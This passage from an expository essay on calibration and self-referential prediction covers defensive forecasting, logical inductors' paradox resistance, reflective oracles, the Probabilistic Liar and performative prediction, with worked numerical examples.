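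The method works only if the random choice stays secret. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, say the usual opponent sees everything except the forecaster's randomisation. They report that against this opponent the calibration error after T rounds can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but generally no faster. If program D runs a randomised predictor with its own coin tosses, D's output is also random, and a forecast near 1/2 is correct. If D can reproduce the predictor's coin tosses, as an adversary could with GMP's primality test, the contradiction returns.

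Randomisation also weakens the link between a credence and the reasons for it. Two forecasters with the same evidence may announce 0.49 and 0.50 only because their coin flips came out differently. This hardly matters to someone who holds the first position and judges forecasts by long-run frequencies, but someone who holds the third has to say which of the two numbers is the judgement.

Gupta and Ramdas replace the coin with a narrow interval, such as 0.49 to 0.50, and score each outcome against the nearer end. With the balances above, a rainy day counts towards 0.50, where it has rained too rarely, and a dry day counts towards 0.49, where it has rained too often. Either outcome therefore improves the record. The error now shrinks like 1/T without randomness, but the forecaster no longer names a single number before the event.

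### Continuous tests and defensive forecasting

The forecaster can remain deterministic if the calibration test is less sharp. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proposed tests that weight each day by a continuous function of the forecast, so a tiny change in the forecast can't move a day from one group to another.

Foster and Hart's *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018) illustrates the effect with a forecaster who faces Dawid's adversary and says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It is dry on every odd day and rains on every even day. An exact test evaluates the two forecasts separately, and each is wrong by about 50 percentage points. A smooth test pools them, and it rained on half the pooled days, as forecast. Foster and Hart prove that for any chosen margin of error and any chosen limit on how quickly the weights may change, some deterministic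 method passes all such tests within that margin, whatever the adversary does, even if the adversary learns each forecast before choosing the weather.

Defensive forecasting is easiest to understand as a bet. In *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005), a player called Skeptic announces before each round the number of tickets, S(p), to buy at each possible forecast p. A ticket costs p and pays 1 if it rains, and a negative S(p) means that Skeptic sells tickets. S(p) must vary continuously with p. Skeptic's gain is S(p) × (y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. The forecaster chooses p by three rules.

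- If S(p) is 0 for some p, announce that p, so that Skeptic makes no bet.
- If S(p) is always positive, announce 1, so that Skeptic pays full price and can't gain.
- If S(p) is always negative, announce 0, so that Skeptic sells for nothing and can't gain.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must be 0 somewhere, so these cases cover every possibility. Skeptic therefore never gains money, whatever the outcome. Vovk and colleagues then construct a Skeptic who would grow rich if the forecasts were badly calibrated. Because the forecaster keeps this Skeptic from gaining money, the forecasts are calibrated. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the general approach as making predictions by correcting past mistakes instead of by foresight.

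This result depends on Skeptic's bets varying continuously with the forecast. Suppose Skeptic could buy one ticket at every forecast below 0.5 and sell one at every forecast from 0.5 up. Against Dawid's weather, Skeptic would gain at least 50 cents a round on $1 tickets. If Skeptic must instead switch gradually from buying to selling between 0.499 and 0.501, the forecaster can say 0.5 and Skeptic places no bet. Vovk and colleagues accept that their forecasts against this adversary tend to 0.5 without being exactly calibrated, but an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision will never notice the miscalibration. Kusum's calibration result for every sequence is likewise consistent with Oakes, because a program that reads a forecast digit by digit can compute only weights that vary continuously with it.

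Someone who knows on which side of 0.5 each forecast falls can predict the weather perfectly. Passing a continuous test is therefore little evidence of accuracy, and passing a weak one is almost none. Vovk and colleagues consider a forecaster whose only goal is to make its average error tend to 0. It can forecast 1 whenever it has rained more often than predicted so far, and 0 otherwise. Against Dawid's adversary, this forecaster predicts 0 and it rains, then predicts 1 and it stays dry, and so on. The average forecast and the frequency of rain both tend to 1/2, but every forecast is as wrong as it could be.

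Passing continuous tests also takes more computation when events have many possible outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012) show in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that a sufficiently fast method for passing these tests would also find approximate equilibria of games efficiently, which they think is unlikely to be possible. With only two outcomes, repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 quickly finds a p at which Skeptic bets almost nothing.

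### Sentences about their own price

A logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, must also price sentences about those prices. Gödel's diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself, much as quining lets a program refer to its own source code. For every day n, the lemma gives a sentence χ_n that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ_n on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. This result, which they call paradox resistance, holds for any rational threshold strictly between $0 and $1.

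If the price on day n were 75 cents, χ_n would be true, and a buyer would make 25 cents on each share. If the price were 85 cents, χ_n would be false, and a seller would keep all 85 cents. The market's prices are computable, so the deductive process eventually proves or disproves χ_n, which settles the bet. If the price were more than some fixed distance from 80 cents on infinitely many days, a patient trader could make unlimited profits this way.

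At a price just under 80 cents, χ_n is true and a whole share would earn 20 cents, but the continuity rule for orders keeps traders from reliably collecting that profit. For example, a permitted trader might buy a whole share at 79 cents or less and shrink the order evenly to zero as the price rises to 80 cents. If the price is a billionth of a dollar below 80 cents, this trader buys one ten-millionth of a share and earns two millionths of a cent. On later days, traders can shrink their orders over a narrower price range, which forces the price ever closer to 80 cents.

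The truth of each sentence depends on its exact price: χ_n is true at 79.99999 cents and false at 80.00001. By recurring unbiasedness, the share of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. The price therefore has to land just below the threshold on roughly four days in five and at or above it on the rest, with no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. On days far enough apart for feedback to arrive between them, the share of true sentences converges to 80%.

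Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks for your credence in the claim "at 10am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". The claim is true if your probability is below 80% at that time and false otherwise, so settling clearly on either side gives you a reason to move back toward 80%. Your credence is stable only when it is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will show.

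Once day n has passed, anyone who computes that day's price to enough decimal places knows whether χ_n is true, just as anyone with a little more time than P can run D. So a credence of 0.8 in χ_n does not reflect ignorance of a remote fact. Like the earlier theorems, this one does not constrain the price on any single day. A logical inductor that sets every price to 0 on day 23 assigns probability 0 to χ₂₃, which is then true.

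Self-reference also limits how far a reasoner should defer to its own later credences, even though they will reflect more computation. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its price on a certain later day is below 50 cents. Someone who learns that the later price will be above 50 cents can conclude that the sentence is false, so they should not adopt that price. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem on self-trust still holds in such cases because its condition "the later price is above p" takes effect gradually as the price rises past p. A reasoner who knows only that the price will be very near 50 cents can't tell whether it will be above or below.

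### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the paradox by letting the predictor answer at random in the one case where any definite answer would be wrong. Their reflective oracle, which Kusum's hypotheses query, takes a program M and a threshold p. The oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

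Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with threshold 0.8 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

| Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the oracle must give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | always 1 | the program never outputs 1, a contradiction |
| below 0.8 | always 0 | the program always outputs 1, a contradiction |
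| exactly 0.8 | either | consistent if the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.2 |

A logical inductor's prices for the corresponding sentences χ_n also end up near 0.8. The market's price fixes the truth value of each χ_n, and 0.8 is the frequency of true sentences over many days. By contrast, the program with the oracle has no fixed output, and 0.8 is the chance that any one run outputs 1. Randomisation at the boundary removes the conflict by making the prediction about a chance event.

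Reflective oracles also give a foundation for game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, much as P tries to match D's output and D tries to differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, neither would have a consistent choice. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle to maximise their expected gain always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. In Matching Pennies, this means both must choose heads with probability 1/2.

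Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, but according to Kusum, the best one can have is an oracle that is limit computable. A program can produce successive guesses that converge to such an oracle's answer probabilities, but there is no sign of how close each guess is. All the programs must also share the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats as critical and hard to justify. Reflective oracles show that probabilistic self-prediction is consistent, but they don't supply a credence to someone who has to predict D with an ordinary computer.

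### The Probabilistic Liar

Philosophers have asked what a rational person should believe when their own credence affects the outcome. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) discusses several such cases, some from Hilary Greaves.

- James must jump across a chasm, and confidence helps. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x.
- Alice wants a promotion from an insecure boss. If her credence that she will get it is x, her chance is 1 − x.
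- In a variant, the boss promotes Alice if her credence is below 0.5 and otherwise doesn't.

James's chance of getting across equals his credence that he will, whatever that credence is, so calibration gives him no reason to prefer one credence to another. If his credence is x, his expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and largest when x is 0.5. He is therefore equally accurate if he is certain he will get across or certain he won't, but of these two, he gets across only if he is certain he will. In Alice's first case, the only stable credence is 0.5. The variant has no stable credence, because her boss responds to her credence as D responds to the prediction of P.

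The general form of the variant, which Bowen calls the Probabilistic Liar, is a sentence that is true if and only if a particular person's credence in it is below 0.5. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that it brings two plausible requirements into conflict: that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, and that a rational person can be confident of what their own credences are.

Suppose Hiro's credence in the sentence is below 0.5. If he can introspect, he is more than 50% confident that his credence in the sentence is below 0.5. The sentence states this, so his credence in it is above 0.5, which contradicts the supposition. His credence must therefore be at least 0.5. By introspection, he is then more than 50% confident that it is at least 0.5, which is the negation of the sentence, so his credences in the sentence and its negation add up to more than 1.

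Caie gives up the laws of probability. He argues that the most accurate state for Hiro is a credence of 0.5 in the sentence and 1 in its negation. The sentence is then false, so the total squared error is 0.25 + 0, whereas the best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, has an error of 0.25 + 0.25.

An example from Greaves casts doubt on this use of accuracy. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a chance of 1/2 of coming out, and her expected squared error is at least 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead gives the first child a credence of 0, all ten are certain to come out and she can predict this, so her total error is only 1. Minimising error would therefore require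 her to deny what she plainly sees.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that we should judge a credence by how well it fits the world, not by what adopting it would bring about. That reply works well for Emily's case, but Hiro still has no precise credence that fits. Catrin Campbell-Moore objects that Caie's measure of accuracy conflicts with his own views on introspection.

Bowen argues that Hiro should suspend judgement, which Bowen represents by a set of credences instead of a single number. This proposal weakens the demand for coherence less than Caie's does. But a new sentence can refer to the contents of the set, and suspending judgement doesn't solve the problem that sentence raises. Bowen argues that Hiro's attitude to it should be indeterminate, and that each further sentence of this kind requires a further level of indeterminacy. Predictors that give intervals face a similar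 difficulty, because someone can write a program that outputs 1 exactly when the midpoint of the interval is below 1/2. An interval from 0 to 1 will still contain the right answer, but it is uninformative.

The conflict also arises without the threshold of 0.5 or measures of accuracy. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) study a formal theory in which sentences about probability have probabilities themselves, and anything the theory proves has probability 1. They show that the theory becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom "if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1".

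The proof uses a sentence λ that is true exactly if λ does not have probability 1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, the statement "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. That statement implies that λ is false, so the negation of λ has probability 1 too, which is impossible. The theory has therefore proved that λ does not have probability 1, and so has proved λ. But anything the theory proves has probability 1, so λ has probability 1, which contradicts what the theory proved.

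Logical inductors avoid the puzzle by meeting both requirements only approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market eventually prices true sentences like "today's price of φ_n is between a and b" near 1 and false ones near 0, provided today's price isn't too close to a or b. This margin shrinks toward zero as the days pass but never reaches it, and the price of χ_n always stays within it. Caie found it implausible that rationality could require poor access to one's own beliefs. A defender can reply that the limitation becomes arbitrarily small and that no physical reasoner knows its credences to infinitely many decimal places, but this doesn't resolve the puzzle for an ideal agent with exact introspection.

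### Predictions that steer the computation

Random formulas can hardly contradict their predictor in this way. The standard translation of a computation into a Boolean formula uses at least one variable for each step, and a predictor that reads a whole formula takes at least one step for each symbol, so a formula that described the predictor's run on itself would have to be longer than itself. Gutfreund and colleagues generate formulas on which an algorithm fails, and these avoid the problem because they describe the algorithm's runs on shorter formulas.

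Programs have no such protection, because a short text can start a long computation. Someone with access to a predictor can write D in a few lines. But D has so little weight under an ordinary distribution over programs that it doesn't affect the Brier score.

The effect is more likely to matter when nobody intends it. Suppose a system predicts whether a solver will finish on a formula, then uses the prediction to decide how to treat the formula. The table gives two possible policies with made-up success rates.

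| What the system does with a credence below 0.5 | Share that finish if the credence is below 0.5 | Share that finish if it is 0.5 or more | Calibrated credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops the solver after a minute instead of an hour | 30% | 60% | 0.3 and 0.6 |
| sends the formula to a much stronger solver | 90% | 20% | none |

Under the first policy, a predictor that always outputs 0.3 and one that always outputs 0.6 are both perfectly calibrated on the same formulas. The 0.3 predictor has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.24, although twice as many formulas are solved under the 0.6 predictor. The second policy treats the predictor the way Alice's boss treats Alice in the variant.

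The designer can repair the second policy by making it continuous. Suppose the system sends a formula to the stronger solver with probability 1 − c, where c is the credence. The share of runs that finish is then 0.9 − 0.7c, which equals c when c is about 0.53. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 and always adopts the last observed share moves to 0.69, 0.42, 0.61 and 0.47, and eventually settles at about 0.53.

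In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave a general theory of such feedback, which they called performative prediction. A prediction rule is stable if retraining on the data it brings about leaves it unchanged. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each rule is scored on the data that rule brings about. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable rule if the predictions affect the data weakly enough. For a single credence and squared error, this means the frequency must change by less than the credence. The factor of 0.7 above satisfies this condition. In Alice's first case the factor is 1, and retraining alternates forever between, say, 0.3 and 0.7.

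Some of the predictors already described could have such effects. Wu's model changes a solver's search, so a forecast of the running time could be wrong if it ignored the model's influence. When a language model outputs an estimate of its chance of proving a conjecture and then controls how long it works on the proof, as may have happened in Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, a low estimate can lead it to stop early and fail.

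In many such cases, rewording the sentence removes the dependence. For example, "This solver would finish on this formula within an hour if left to run" has the same truth value whatever the system decides. To score credences in that sentence, the system's owner can let the solver run for the full hour on a random 5% of the formulas, regardless of the prediction. Rewording can't remove the dependence for D, because D only runs the predictor and reverses its answer.
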